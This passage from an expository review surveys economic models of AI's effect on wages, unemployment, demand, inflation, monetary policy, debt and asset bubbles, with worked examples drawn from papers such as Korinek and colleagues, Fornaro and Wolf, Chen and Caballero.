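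Fifty-two percent of respondents expect that by 2030 AI will be able to run a small online business with no employees. Thirty-nine percent expect it to make a Nobel-level discovery by then, and 40 percent say it never will. The median respondent expects AI to master six of the eight tasks, people to use it for 40 percent of what it can do, and a displaced worker to need about eight months to find a new job. But about 30 percent think AI saves no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49 percent think it at least halves the time.

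Korinek and colleagues ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who answered all the questions for 2030. The median GDP gain is 8.6 percent over the no-AI path, and the median unemployment rate is 4.6 percent. For the middle half of respondents, the GDP gain ranges from 3 to 19 percent. Respondents did not forecast these outcomes directly, and the model uses the substantial scenario's values for everything the survey left out, including the creation of new tasks and the supply of capital. Using those values pulls the results towards that scenario.

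The conversion from the eight tasks to a share of the economy is the weakest step. Cognitive workers' answers about the eight tasks imply that AI will be able to do 71 percent of knowledge work by 2030. When asked about their own working hours, the same workers gave a median of 27 percent. Using that figure, AI would affect about 17 percent of the economy's tasks, below even the modest scenario's 20 percent.

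### Lower pay or fewer jobs

Korinek and colleagues reran the model with different speeds of wage adjustment. The results for the extreme scenario show what produces its unemployment:

| Time for half of a wage gap to close | Cognitive wage | Cognitive unemployment | Total unemployment | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, wages adjust at once | −42.2% | 2.6% | 3.1% | +36.6% |
| 1 year | −11.5% | 17.9% | 11.9% | +32.4% |
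| 2.4 years | −2.9% | 21.7% | 13.9% | +30.5% |
| About 7 years | +2.8% | 24.0% | 15.2% | +29.2% |

With fully flexible wages, unemployment is lower than the normal 3.8 percent, even though changing occupation is just as hard as in the other rows. Cognitive workers keep their jobs because their pay falls by 42 percent. Difficult job search on its own therefore does not cause mass unemployment in this model. When wages adjust slowly, people lose their jobs, and the search penalty then keeps them out of work. The first row looks best for workers if judged only by the unemployment rate, but that rate leaves out the fall in cognitive workers' pay.

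The evidence is mixed on which row is most realistic. Employers usually change base pay about once a year and rarely cut it, which suggests that wages adjust very slowly. But the wages of new hires follow productivity closely, and displaced workers often accept 10 to 20 percent less in their next job. Korinek and colleagues choose a half-life of one year because they expect a large, visible and permanent shock to overcome the usual resistance to pay cuts, as recessions have done before.

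The supply of capital mainly affects average wages. In the main version, a 1 percent higher rental rate brings in 3 percent more capital, and the average wage in the extreme scenario ends up 9.7 percent above its no-AI path. If the higher rate brings in only 1 percent more capital, the average wage ends up 9.2 percent below that path. With unlimited capital at the old return, it ends up 30.1 percent above. The corresponding figures in the substantial scenario are 2.1, −1.6 and 5.6 percent.

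Korinek and colleagues say that their value of 3 is more generous than five years of saving at historical rates would justify. They defend it by arguing that AI mostly needs computing equipment, which investors worldwide finance and builders can complete within a year or two. But the model omits the link between growth and interest rates. In the earlier example, growth of 15 percent a year required an interest rate of 23.5 percent, but the net return in the extreme scenario, with similar growth, is only 8.3 percent. Adding this link, which they plan to do, would probably make capital scarcer and wages lower.

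In a case that combines unfavourable assumptions, AI spreads and improves as in the substantial scenario, but automation, new tasks and job search follow the extreme one, and capital responds weakly. GDP is then 7.2 percent higher than without AI, while labour income is lower by 4.3 percent of GDP. Keeping cognitive workers' income at its no-AI level would take 84 percent of the GDP gain.

### Adoption as an assumption

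None of these results is a forecast of how fast firms will adopt AI. In each scenario, AI use follows an S-shaped curve from its level in mid-2026 to a value the modeller chooses for 2030. Within the model, no change in wages, taxes or the price of AI can alter the speed of adoption, although Peter McCrory, a co-author, told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the scenarios "are not predetermined".

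This causes problems when prices move a lot. In the extreme scenario, AI initially costs 55 percent less than a worker on the average task it automates. After the 42 percent pay cut in the flexible-wage version, it would cost only about 22 percent less, even before counting the higher price of capital. Many firms would have little reason to adopt AI quickly, and for some tasks they might prefer workers again, but adoption in the model continues at the same speed.

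The simplest alternative is the cost comparison from the basic task-based model, where adoption responds to wages but happens instantly. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) combines the two approaches. The relative costs of AI and a worker help determine which tasks firms automate, but the share of suitable tasks they automate rises over time along an imposed S-curve.

Fixed costs give firms a reason to delay adopting AI. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that adoption has more than quadrupled from 5 percent in 2022, rising very quickly among technology companies and more slowly elsewhere. Firms must either pay heavily for their own models and data or wait until general-purpose systems are accurate enough. Productivity may also fall at first while a company reorganizes its work.

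Waiting to adopt AI can be rational. Suppose an AI system costs $100,000 to install and saves a firm $30,000 a year for five years. Installing it now earns a profit of $50,000. If next year's version costs the same and saves $50,000 a year, waiting leaves only four years of savings but raises the profit to $100,000. The faster AI improves, the more a firm can gain by waiting. Economists call models of this choice real-options models, and *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies one to companies' adoption of AI. A modeller who assumes that better AI always speeds up adoption misses this effect.

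Firms also have to consider the cost of dismissing workers. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates AI systems applying for jobs alongside 300 people at 25 firms. A firm replaces a worker with a capable AI system if the wage saving over 12 periods exceeds the firing cost. If the wage is 1 per period, AI costs 0.7 and the firing cost is 2, the saving is 3.6, so the firm replaces the worker. If AI costs 0.9, the saving is only 1.2, so the firm keeps the worker.

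At an AI cost of 0.7, unemployment rises by 4.1 percentage points. This increase depends heavily on how much more customers buy when prices fall. It is 7.2 points when a 1 percent price cut raises sales by 1.5 percent, but only 0.3 points when the same cut raises sales by 8 percent, because firms then expand and hire. If firms cannot create new positions, unemployment rises by 23.7 points.

Fofanah also finds that unemployment rises most, by 9.2 percentage points, when AI costs as much as a person. This result reflects the model's set-up more than real labour markets. The supply of AI applicants is unlimited and they need no time to find openings, so they often fill jobs before a suitable person applies, even though the firm saves nothing. A real firm would have little reason to buy AI at that price. Wages are also fixed, so they can't adjust to keep people employed as they do in the flexible-wage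 version of the Anthropic Institute model.

*How Organizations Use AI* (2026), based on data about ChatGPT use in organizations, describes adoption as only the beginning of deployment, since firms still have to learn where the technology fits into their work. Larger firms and those with more intangible assets may also be better able to benefit. To represent this, a model would need firms that differ from one another and invest in learning, but current data provide little evidence of how quickly that investment produces benefits.

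An imposed adoption curve helps when comparing scenarios because everyone can see the assumption. It is unsuitable for estimating the effect of an AI tax or a hiring subsidy, because adoption cannot respond to either. Even a rough model of firms' choices is better for such questions.

### What the omissions would change

If Korinek and colleagues added sticky prices and the resulting spiral of job losses and weak demand, unemployment would probably be higher and GDP lower, especially in the extreme scenario. But Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some reviewers pointed to an opposite effect, the demand added by building data centres, which the model also omits.

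Business cycles could make the results better or worse. A recession would lower the job-finding rate just when displaced workers need new jobs, while a boom would help them find work. Financial disruption would mostly make the results worse. If investors lost confidence in AI companies, spending and employment would fall. But less money would also be available for data centres, so AI might spread more slowly and displace fewer people later.

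Rapid progress in robotics would raise output but could remove the main protection for workers in the model. The large wage gains in construction, care and transport depend on machines not doing that work. If robots could do it, those gains would shrink, and displaced cognitive workers would have fewer jobs to move into. The average wage could fall even as GDP rises further, particularly if capital remained scarce.

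Adding feedback from automation to research would raise growth and probably speed up displacement. In the model, AI increases the research budget only by increasing GDP, and even in the extreme scenario the stock of ideas is 0.6 percent larger by 2030. New ideas do not improve AI itself. The assumed productivity path is meant to include the gains from AI that improves AI, so a modeller who adds the feedback must also lower that path to avoid counting those gains twice.

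Two smaller omissions affect workers in opposite ways. The model leaves out the deepening of automation, which would raise output and support the labour share. It also leaves out the wage loss from missing experience, so a displaced worker who finds a job in the other group immediately earns the full wage there. In the extreme scenario, an office worker who becomes an electrician therefore gets a raise, whereas displaced workers in past studies usually took a pay cut.

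The model fixes the size of the labour force, so everyone who loses a job keeps looking for another. In reality, some would retire, study or give up. Measured unemployment could then be lower than in the scenarios even if no more people had jobs, so the employment figures are a better guide to the damage. Some reviewers also question whether cognitive employment would fall. If legal advice or software became cheaper and customers bought enough more of it, these occupations could grow. With σ at 0.5, the model largely excludes this possibility.

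## Adding money, sticky wages and weak demand

Korinek and colleagues' model leaves out the spiral of job losses and weak demand, because everything the economy produces is sold, even in the extreme scenario. A model can represent such a spiral only if goods can go unsold. Economists usually make that possible by adding a central bank and prices or wages that are set in money and adjust slowly.

### Why the basic model has no money

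The standard general-equilibrium model, named after Arrow and Debreu, has a single market day. On that day, households and firms agree on everything they will ever buy or sell, including deliveries that depend on later events, such as wheat next August if the harvest fails. They know all the prices, and each household can spend up to the value of the goods and labour it sells. Starr (2017), in *Why Is There Money?*, calls this "one grand transaction". Money carries value from one transaction to the next, so an economy with only one transaction does not need it.

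In a model without money, as in the example of accountants and builders, total spending cannot fall short, because everyone who offers labour also orders goods of equal value. Saving does not change this, because a household that saves is ordering goods for a later date, and producers receive that order today. In an economy with money, a saver can keep the money instead, and producers do not learn what it will buy or when.

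### Hahn's problem

In 1965, Frank Hahn showed that if paper money is added to such a system and people hold it only to exchange it for something else, then under the usual conditions the model always has an equilibrium in which money is worthless (restated in Hellwig 1993, *The challenge of monetary theory*). If people expect money to buy nothing, nobody gives up goods for it, so the expectation is correct. All other trade continues as before, because trade in the model does not depend on money. There may also be an equilibrium in which money has value, but proving that the model has an equilibrium does not prove that it has one of this kind.

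A known final date makes the problem worse. Duffie explains in *Money in General Equilibrium Theory* (1990) that money left over on the last day seems to buy nothing, so nobody accepts it then. Knowing this, nobody accepts it the day before either, and so on back to the present. Models without a final date avoid this. Young people can accept money for their labour and spend it in old age, provided they expect the next generation to accept it too.

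Hellwig points out that this solution works only if people have no better way to save. Suppose a bond costs $100, pays $5 a year forever, and is as easy to spend as cash. After 21 years it has paid $105 in interest, so its owner has more than someone who kept $100 in cash, even if the bond is now worthless. People would prefer cash only if they expected the bond's price to fall by more than the interest it pays, and the price cannot keep falling that fast forever. Eventually, nobody with realistic expectations would hold cash. Since people do hold it, a model with both assets has to make money easier to spend than bonds.

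### Ways to include money

One remedy is to put money in the utility function, which describes what makes households better off. Households then value the purchasing power of the money they hold, as well as the goods they consume. They hold less money when interest rates rise, which seems realistic. But the modeller assumes that money is useful instead of explaining why.

Another remedy is a cash requirement, under which people must pay for certain goods with money they already hold. Hellwig objects that in a model with one central market, this rule only stops people from making trades they want to make. During a slump in such a model, for example, only the rule prevents unemployed workers from working directly in return for the goods that firms can't sell. In reality such swaps fail because the steel mill has no bread to offer a steelworker and the baker doesn't need a steelworker, and money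 helps people trade despite this mismatch.

Search models of money, in which people search for trading partners rather than jobs, begin with this difficulty. In Hellwig's 1976 model, people meet at random in pairs, and no two people ever want each other's goods. For example, a fisherman wants bread, the baker wants shoes and the shoemaker wants fish. They can't barter, but they can all trade if they accept money.

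Starr instead gives each pair of goods its own trading post, so barter among 100 goods could require 4,950 posts. The model's government accepts its own money for taxes, which gives the money value, and spends so much of it that trading goods for money becomes cheap. Trade then moves to the 100 posts where people exchange goods for money. The model explains why money has value and why people use it everywhere, but the explanation depends on a large government and on trading costs that fall as volume rises.

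Central banks mostly use New Keynesian models, which avoid Hahn's problem without solving it. Many of these models contain no stock of money. Money is the unit in which firms state prices and wages, and the central bank sets the interest rate on loans in that unit. These prices or wages adjust slowly, which is called nominal rigidity, so a change in the central bank's rate also changes the real interest rate (the rate minus expected inflation). If the real rate is too high, people spend too little to buy everything the economy could produce.

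| Approach | What it explains | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Money in the utility function | How much money people hold at different interest rates | Holding money makes people better off |
| Cash requirement | Why people hold money that pays less than bonds | Buyers must use cash for certain goods |
| Search and trading-post models | Why people use money instead of barter | People trade in pairs, or each pair of goods has its own costly market |
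| New Keynesian models | How interest rates affect output, jobs and inflation | Everyone accepts the unit of account, and prices or wages adjust slowly |

The New Keynesian approach suits most questions about AI, jobs and inflation over the next few years, because the answers depend on whether spending keeps up with what the economy can produce. It would be a poor choice for studying whether AI changes what people use as money, because it takes that as given.

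### When machines earn the income

*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) adds nominal rigidity to a task-based model. Machines can do a share J of all tasks, and AI raises J. Capital is cheap enough that firms automate every task they can. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, so each task always receives the same share of spending. Capital therefore receives a share J of income, and workers receive 1 − J.

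The model has two kinds of household. Workers spend all their wages and have no savings. Capitalists, the richest 10 percent, own all the capital and earn no wages. They value wealth for its own sake as well as for what it can buy, and they save a larger share of each extra dollar as they get richer. Nominal wages adjust slowly, so firms that cannot sell their output employ fewer people.

Let S be capitalists' consumption plus investment. Total output, Y, must equal total spending:

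Y = (1 − J)Y + S

Subtracting workers' spending from both sides leaves JY = S, so

Y = S/J

As an invented example, suppose output is 100 and J is 0.40, so workers spend 60 and S is 40. AI then raises J to 0.45. If S stays at 40, output falls 11 percent, to 88.9. Workers' income falls from 60 to 48.9 because they receive a smaller share of a smaller total. To keep output at 100, S would have to rise 12.5 percent, to 45. Full employment would take even more spending, because AI also raises potential output, the amount the economy can produce when everyone who wants a job has one. If potential output rises to 105, S must rise 18 percent, to 47.25, to reach full employment.

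The equation JY = S means that capitalists and firms must together spend as much as capital earns, which gives a simple check on other forecasts. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, capital income in 2030 is 81 percent higher than without AI. If workers spend exactly what they earn, capitalists' consumption and investment together must also be 81 percent higher, or some of the extra output will go unsold. Their model assumes that this spending will happen.

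Fornaro and Wolf describe the slump as a failure of coordination. A firm that automates cuts its costs and expects to sell more, but the workers it replaces buy less from other firms. If many firms automate at once, sales can fall even at the firms that automated.

### How the interest rate changes the result

Automation should raise S because firms need more machines for the newly automated tasks, and because a larger share of income for capital makes its owners wealthier, so they consume more. Weak sales should lower S by reducing investment and wealth. In Fornaro and Wolf's model without investment adjustment costs, these effects cancel out exactly if the central bank holds the real interest rate constant. S then depends only on total capital income, and the rise in J offsets the fall in Y. Output therefore falls in proportion to the rise in J.

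A lower interest rate breaks this balance because it encourages investment and discourages saving. The natural rate is the interest rate that keeps everyone employed. In the simulation, it first rises because firms invest heavily to use the new technology. Once they have built the machines, it falls below its starting level because income has shifted from workers to capitalists, who save a larger share of it.

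The simulation raises J from 0.40 to 0.43, closing half the remaining gap each year. Fornaro and Wolf choose machine productivity so that potential output eventually rises by 10 percent. They call this calibration highly speculative and say that a careful estimate would need a much richer model. The table shows long-run results for three cases. Of the changes it lists, Fornaro and Wolf report only the 10 percent, and the rest are new calculations from the paper's equations and parameter values.

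| Change from the starting point | Real rate held constant | Lower bound stops rate cuts | Full employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return on capital, from 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| Capitalists' consumption plus investment (S) | 0 | +9.9% | +18.3% |
| Output | −7.0% | +2.2% | +10.0% |
| Employment | −12.8% | −5.9% | 0 |
| Workers' income | −11.6% | −2.9% | +4.5% |

The same technology lowers workers' income by 12 percent in one column and raises it by 4.5 percent in another, where the only difference is a real interest rate 0.8 percentage points lower. Central banks often change rates by more than that within a year, so the first column is best read as a benchmark for what happens when policymakers don't respond. The result also shows that long-run spending in this model is sensitive to the interest rate, so the direction of the effects is more believable than their size.

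The middle column represents the zero lower bound. Central banks cannot cut their rate far below zero, because people would hold cash instead. Fornaro and Wolf assume that investors accept a return 5 percentage points lower on bonds than on capital, because bonds are easier to sell. The real interest rate on bonds therefore starts at only 0.5 percent, and full employment eventually requires about −0.35 percent. The central bank cuts the rate no further than zero, and because of that small gap the economy loses most of the gain from AI. Low investment also leaves the economy with fewer machines, so the total loss is larger than the loss from unemployment alone.

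This trap depends on where the floor on interest rates is. For simplicity, the paper puts the floor under the real rate, but the actual limit applies to the nominal rate. With steady inflation of 2 percent, a nominal rate of zero is a real rate of −2 percent, and a central bank that could go that low would avoid the trap under the same parameters. The trap could return if the labour share fell by more or if interest rates started lower.

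### Inflation before the benefits

Cutting interest rates enough to keep everyone employed can raise inflation at first, even though AI makes the economy more productive. At full employment, the real wage equals workers' share of income multiplied by potential output per worker. Suppose J rises from 0.40 to 0.45, so that workers' share falls from 60 to 55 percent, while potential output per worker rises by only 3 percent. The real wage then has to fall by 5.6 percent, so if nominal wages don't move, prices have to rise by 5.9 percent. Prices could stay the same only if potential output per worker rose by 9.1 percent.

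In Fornaro and Wolf's simulation, productivity rises only a little at first because firms have not yet built the extra machines. With the paper's parameter values, keeping full employment in the first year requires inflation of about 2.2 percent, in an economy where prices are normally stable. Inflation later falls slightly below target as new machines raise productivity. If the central bank insists on stable prices from the start, it must keep interest rates higher, and employment falls.

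The early phase could therefore combine fast productivity growth, high inflation and a weak labour market. Fornaro and Wolf expect this especially from what Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so technologies", which replace workers but raise productivity only a little. A much more productive technology could lower prices immediately, so the simulated inflation does not apply to all AI.

### Employment subsidies

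Fornaro and Wolf suggest employment subsidies, or cuts in labour taxes, because they can help with both inflation and weak demand. The government taxes capitalists to pay part of each firm's wage bill. This makes labour cheaper for firms, which holds down prices, and gives workers more income, which they spend.

In the invented example with J at 0.45 and S fixed at 40, a subsidy of 8.3 percent of wages would restore output to 100. Firms would pay 55 for labour, the government would add 5, and workers would again spend 60. The example ignores any cut in capitalists' spending caused by the tax that funds the subsidy. In the paper's fixed-investment model, capitalists' consumption depends on the value of their capital, so a lump-sum tax does not directly reduce their consumption.

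If the economy is already at full employment, a subsidy increases workers' spending, so the central bank has to raise interest rates to prevent overheating, and the higher rates reduce investment. In a slump, the extra sales encourage firms to invest. The paper also assumes that the subsidy is too small to change which tasks firms automate. A large subsidy could make workers cheaper than machines for some tasks, and the model would then have to determine J instead of taking it as given.

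Fornaro and Wolf say they are not predicting a slump, or even calling it the most likely outcome. Their simulations include only AI's effect on automation. If AI also speeds up research, the prospect of faster growth could increase investment and capitalists' consumption enough to raise demand. The model also has no foreign trade and no unemployment benefits, which would support the spending of people who lose their jobs.

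### When demand could collapse

In Fornaro and Wolf's model, a low enough interest rate can always restore spending. Imas examines a more extreme case, in which the owners of capital already have almost everything they want. On an imaginary island, 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts, and each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day. When machines take over all the work, the workers have no income. The machines could produce 10,000 units, but the owners buy only 200.

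To find out when output would fall, Imas gives each group a marginal propensity to consume, the fraction of an extra dollar that it spends. Households also do some baseline spending that does not depend on their income. Without investment, output is

Y = baseline spending ÷ (1 − average propensity to consume)

where the average is weighted by each group's share of income. In his numerical example, workers receive 60 percent of income and spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, while owners spend 20 cents. The average is 0.62. With baseline spending of 38, output is 38/0.38, or 100. AI then cuts the labour share to 5 percent, and the average falls to 0.235. Prices drop by 30 percent, but people already have enough of most goods, so baseline spending rises only to 40. Output falls to 40/0.765, or about 52.

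Imas considers such a collapse unlikely, partly because the labour share would have to fall a long way. How far depends on how strongly people respond to lower prices. With his propensities to consume, if cheaper goods raise baseline spending by 50 percent, output falls only when the labour share drops below 33 percent. If baseline spending doubles, the threshold is 6 percent. But with the 5 percent rise in his own example, the threshold is about 57 percent, and the labour share in Korinek and colleagues' "substantial" scenario is already below that, at 56.1 percent. His optimism therefore depends on his other arguments.

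One objection is that people keep finding new things to want. Electric light became so cheap that households now spend little on it, and they spend money on air conditioning, foreign travel and video games instead. Owners of capital might buy AI companions or treatments that extend life, and firms would invest to supply them. This is a strong objection to the island story, in which nobody can invent a third good. It is weaker over a few years, since new industries take time to grow.

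Investment is the other large omission from the simple formula. Normally, unspent income lowers interest rates until firms want to borrow it. Imas adds investment to the example, starting at 15 percent of output. After the labour share collapses, investment would have to exceed 50 percent of output to keep production at 100. If interest rates cannot fall far enough to raise investment that much, firms invest less because sales are weak, and output drops to about 37. He regards this as an extreme case because it combines nearly complete automation with owners whose wants are satisfied and a government that does nothing.

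Governments would probably act before output fell that far. Imas favours a public fund that owns part of the country's capital and, like Alaska's Permanent Fund, pays residents a dividend. People could not sell their shares in it. Dividends raise the average propensity to consume in the formula because they give income to people who spend most of it. He concludes that weak demand is a reason to expect slower growth from AI, but probably not a shrinking economy. He adds that GDP is a poor measure of the harm, because it could keep growing while millions of people lose their main source of income.

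### What a central bank would see

A central bank has to judge whether spending is too weak or too strong before it knows how much AI will raise output. Lenzu (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy*, a paper by an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, uses two New Keynesian equations to organize the problem. In simplified form, they are

inflation = λ × cost gap + β × expected inflation

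output gap = expected output gap − (1/θ) × (real rate + credit spread − natural rate) + demand shocks

The output gap is the difference between actual and potential output. The cost gap is how far firms' real cost of producing one more unit is above its normal level, and λ determines how strongly costs affect inflation. β is the weight on expected inflation. The credit spread is the extra interest that private borrowers pay, and θ means the same as in the earlier equation for interest rates and growth.

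Kevin Warsh, a former Federal Reserve governor, argued in November 2025 that AI would be a strong disinflationary force. Lenzu answers that AI lowers inflation only if it raises productivity by more than it raises the real cost of firms' inputs. If the prices of a firm's labour, electricity and computing rise by 3 percent and its productivity rises by 1 percent, its unit costs rise by about 2 percent. The temporary fall in productivity while firms reorganize would raise unit costs further. Liberty Street Economics' *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a shorter account by the same author, cites higher prices for memory chips, which are now raising the prices of consumer electronics.

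Expected gains can also raise demand before they arrive. In the third quarter of 2025, capital spending rose more than 65 percent from a year earlier at five large technology companies, and 9 percent at the rest of the S&P 500. Lenzu estimates that AI-related spending added at least one percentage point to US growth. He also cites research by Aldasoro and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements, which found that AI tends to raise inflation temporarily if people expect the gains, but lower it if they don't.

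Fornaro and Wolf therefore warn of early inflation, as does Lenzu, but they would look for different signs of it. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, real wages fall as prices rise when the central bank tries to maintain employment. Inflation from an investment boom would more likely come with strong demand for workers and materials. A central bank cannot tell which of these is happening from a rise in inflation alone.

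AI could also change λ. Firms that use automated pricing can change their prices more often, so higher costs reach customers sooner. Lenzu's formula for λ includes the share of firms that reset their prices each period. If that share rises from 25 to 50 percent a quarter and nothing else changes, inflation responds about six times as strongly to a given cost gap. But AI may also lead firms to match their competitors' prices more closely, or strengthen the largest firms, and either could weaken the response. Lenzu finds no theoretical reason to expect one effect to outweigh the other.

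The natural rate is just as hard to estimate. In the earlier interest-rate example, the natural rate was 4 percent when growth was 2 percent. If expected potential growth rises to 3 percent, the natural rate rises to 5.5 percent, and a central bank that kept its real rate at 4 percent would stimulate the economy by mistake. If AI has only a level effect, the natural rate eventually returns to 4 percent, and a bank that stayed at 5.5 percent would cause unnecessary unemployment. Greater saving by the rich, or by workers who fear for their jobs, could also push the natural rate down while faster growth pushes it up.

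It may take years to tell from output data whether an economy is overheating or catching up with higher potential output, because the two can look the same. The Federal Reserve faced this problem in the late 1990s, when information technology began to raise US productivity growth by about one percentage point. Its chairman, Alan Greenspan, resisted calls for large interest rate rises because he believed, correctly, that potential output had increased. Unemployment fell well below the level economists had considered sustainable, but this did not cause persistent inflation. The gain in productivity growth faded after roughly a decade, which nobody could have known at the time.

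Lenzu recommends that central banks keep their existing goals but rely less on estimates of the output gap. Data on firms' costs and on how often they change prices would show more directly whether inflation comes from AI adoption or from excess demand. Central banks would still face a conflict if adoption raised costs while companies borrowed against profits that AI had yet to produce, because higher interest rates would help contain inflation but make those debts harder to repay.

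## Adding debt and asset prices

Companies that borrow against profits AI has yet to produce may be unable to repay. Most growth models cannot represent this because they have no lenders who could lose money.

### Why growth models leave out banks and bubbles

In many growth models, all households are alike, or one planner decides for everyone, as in GATE. Any debt in these models would cancel out because people would owe it to themselves. Models with several groups usually assume that borrowers repay as promised, so banks have no role.

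In the strict sense, a bubble is a price above the value of the income an asset will produce. Investors hold such an asset only if they expect the excess to grow as fast as other investments do. Suppose other investments earn 5 percent, the economy grows by 2 percent, and the bubble starts at 10 percent of annual output. It would exceed a year's output after about 80 years, and eventually nobody could afford to buy it. Investors who foresee this won't buy today. Jean Tirole showed in 1985 that a bubble can last if the interest rate is below the growth rate, but most growth models assume the opposite.

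Leaving finance out of a model can greatly change its results over a few years, because one borrower's losses can force others to cut back. Some invented examples show how macroeconomists represent this.

Many models limit borrowing to a fraction of the borrower's collateral, as Nobuhiro Kiyotaki and John Moore's 1997 model does. Suppose a company owns chips worth $100 million, owes $80 million, and may borrow at most 80 percent of the chips' value. If chip prices fall by 5 percent, the chips are worth $95 million and the company's equity falls from $20 million to $15 million. With that equity it can hold only $75 million of chips, so it has to sell $20 million worth. If many companies do this at once, prices fall again.

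Other models limit how much the lender can lend. For example, a bank with $100 million of loans and $10 million of its own capital may have to keep capital at 10 percent of loans or more. If it loses $2 million on loans for data centres, it has $98 million of loans left, but its remaining $8 million of capital supports only $80 million. It therefore cuts another $18 million of lending, perhaps to firms that have nothing to do with AI.

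Asset prices can start these chains when they depend on what investors believe. A share that pays $4 a year is worth $100 if investors require an 8 percent return and expect the payment to grow by 4 percent a year. If they come to expect 3 percent growth, it is worth $80.

Each feature adds parameters that are hard to estimate. Borrowing limits matter mainly when borrowers reach them, so data from calm years are of little use for estimating what happens in a crisis.

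### A boom that undermines existing debts

In March 2026 Xupeng Chen, of New York University's electrical and computer engineering department, published *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, a stress test of the economy under deliberately harsh assumptions. Banks granted mortgages to well-paid professionals assuming their skills would stay scarce, and investors lent to software companies assuming their revenue would keep growing. If AI succeeds in making cognitive work cheap, output can rise while these borrowers lose the income they need to repay.

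The simulated downturn is a version of the spiral of job losses and weak demand, in which weak sales squeeze firms' profits and so make them automate faster. New tasks for workers push the other way. Consumption in the model is

consumption = 0.85 × labour income + 0.15 × capital income

so if 10 percent of total income moves from workers to owners of capital, consumption falls by 7 percent of output. The top fifth of earners account for 47 to 65 percent of US consumer spending, and their jobs are among the most exposed to AI, which makes the effect larger.

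Chen links income to debt through a formula for default. In Chen's example, a typical borrower earns 1.5 times the payments due and has a 2.1 percent chance of defaulting within a year. That chance rises to 18 percent after a permanent 20 percent pay cut and to 40 percent after a 30 percent cut. If AI also lowers prices, wages buy more, but mortgage payments stay the same in dollars. Chen adds that a wider crisis would occur only if the income losses last, hit many borrowers at once, and leave them unable to renegotiate their loans.

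Three scenarios assume that AI capability grows by 5, 20 or 40 percent a year. At 5 percent, new tasks roughly keep pace. At 20 percent, consumption falls by 5 to 12 percent over ten years without government action, compared with 5 percent in the recession of 2007–09. At 40 percent, it falls by 15 to 30 percent. The effect on GDP is ambiguous because productivity is rising.

Chen also ran the model 2,000 times with randomly drawn parameters. In the median run, new tasks absorb the displaced workers, but in about 14 percent of runs demand falls short by more than 30 percent. That share depends on the ranges from which Chen drew the parameters, so it is not the probability of a crisis.

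The calibration has several weak points:

- **Spending by owners of capital.** The equation forces the two spending rates to add up to 1. Chen acknowledges that estimates for capital income are 0.30 to 0.40, not 0.15. At 0.35, the same shift in income lowers consumption by 5 percent of output instead of 7.
- **The threshold for a runaway decline.** The paper gives a formula for how fast AI must improve before the spiral feeds itself. With the paper's own parameter values, the answer is at least 44 percent a year. All three scenarios are below that, yet Chen describes the 40 percent scenario as explosive.
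- **The proof.** The stability condition in the main text implies that a stronger reaction to weak sales makes the economy more stable. The threshold formula implies the opposite.
- **Defaults.** They do not feed back into the simulation. Lenders never cut credit and nobody sells a house, so the simulated decline is about wages and spending, with the debt calculation set beside it.

The evidence for the first step is also thin. Among 22 occupation groups, those more exposed to AI had slower wage growth between 2019 and 2023. But the same was true between 2015 and 2019, before generative AI, and the additional slowdown after 2019 is not statistically significant.

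These problems cast more doubt on the numbers than on the general mechanism. Lenders rely on borrowers' future incomes, so a lasting fall in professional pay would weaken loans that looked safe when banks made them. Chen lists observations that would count against the scenario by 2028, including normal wage growth in exposed occupations and no rise in defaults among borrowers tied to AI-exposed sectors.

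### Overvaluation that pays for real capital

Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, starts from the opposite concern, that investors expect too much of AI. He argues that excessively high share prices can still leave the economy permanently richer, because they encourage companies to build.

Asset prices affect investment through Tobin's q, the market value of installed capital divided by its replacement cost. When q is above its normal level, the capital stock grows. With the illustrative parameter values in the paper's June 2026 version, a valuation 20 percent above normal makes capital grow by about 7 percent a year.

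The second ingredient is saving. As in Fornaro and Wolf's model, owners of capital value wealth for its own sake, so the richer they are, the lower the return they accept:

required return = impatience ÷ (1 + m × wealth)

where m measures how much they value wealth itself. AI moves income towards these owners. It also slows the usual fall in the return on capital, because AI does the work of additional employees, and each new machine therefore has more labour to work with. Together these forces allow the economy to settle at either of two levels of capital. The table shows both, as new calculations from the June parameter values, which Caballero chose for illustration and did not fit to data.

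| | Low-capital economy | High-capital economy |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 100 | 131 |
| Output | 100 | 110 |
| Wage | 100 | 103 |
| Workers' share of income | 67% | 62% |
| Interest rate | 3.0% | 2.6% |

Investors with accurate expectations never take the economy from the first column to the second, because they would have to pay high prices from the start and returns along the way would be too low to justify those prices. Investors who overestimate returns do pay them. With the same parameter values, capital has to grow by about 11 percent before the high-capital economy can sustain itself, which would take about a year and a half if valuations stayed 20 percent above normal.

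The boom is fragile because optimism fades as returns disappoint. In the June version, after t years, investors' estimate of the extra return is their initial estimate divided by (1 + ht), where h is how quickly they learn. Suppose one group initially expects an extra 6 percentage points and has an h of 1, while another expects 3 points and has an h of 0.1. After three years, the first group expects only 1.5 extra points and the second still expects 2.3, so moderate optimism that fades slowly can lead to more investment than extreme optimism that fades quickly.

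If the correction comes after capital has passed the threshold, prices fall gradually and the machines remain. If it comes earlier, prices drop suddenly, investment largely stops and the capital stock shrinks to its old level. Prices return to normal in both cases, so a fall in AI shares would not by itself show that the boom had failed. In Caballero's January version, a loss of confidence could cause a self-fulfilling crash, whereas in the later versions disappointing returns end the boom.

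Interest rates rise during the boom and end up lower if it succeeds, as in Fornaro and Wolf's simulation. A commentary in Fortune (2026) cites work by Patrick Moran and Albert Queralto showing that interest rates affect how much firms innovate and adopt new technology. A central bank that raises rates to contain the boom could therefore stop it before it reaches the threshold.

In this model, wages never fall below their starting level, even after a failed boom. That result depends heavily on the assumptions that owners finance the investment by consuming less and that nobody borrows, defaults or becomes unemployed. If owners had bought their shares with borrowed money, a sudden drop in prices could force them to sell, as in the chip example, and the damage could spread to firms and workers outside AI.

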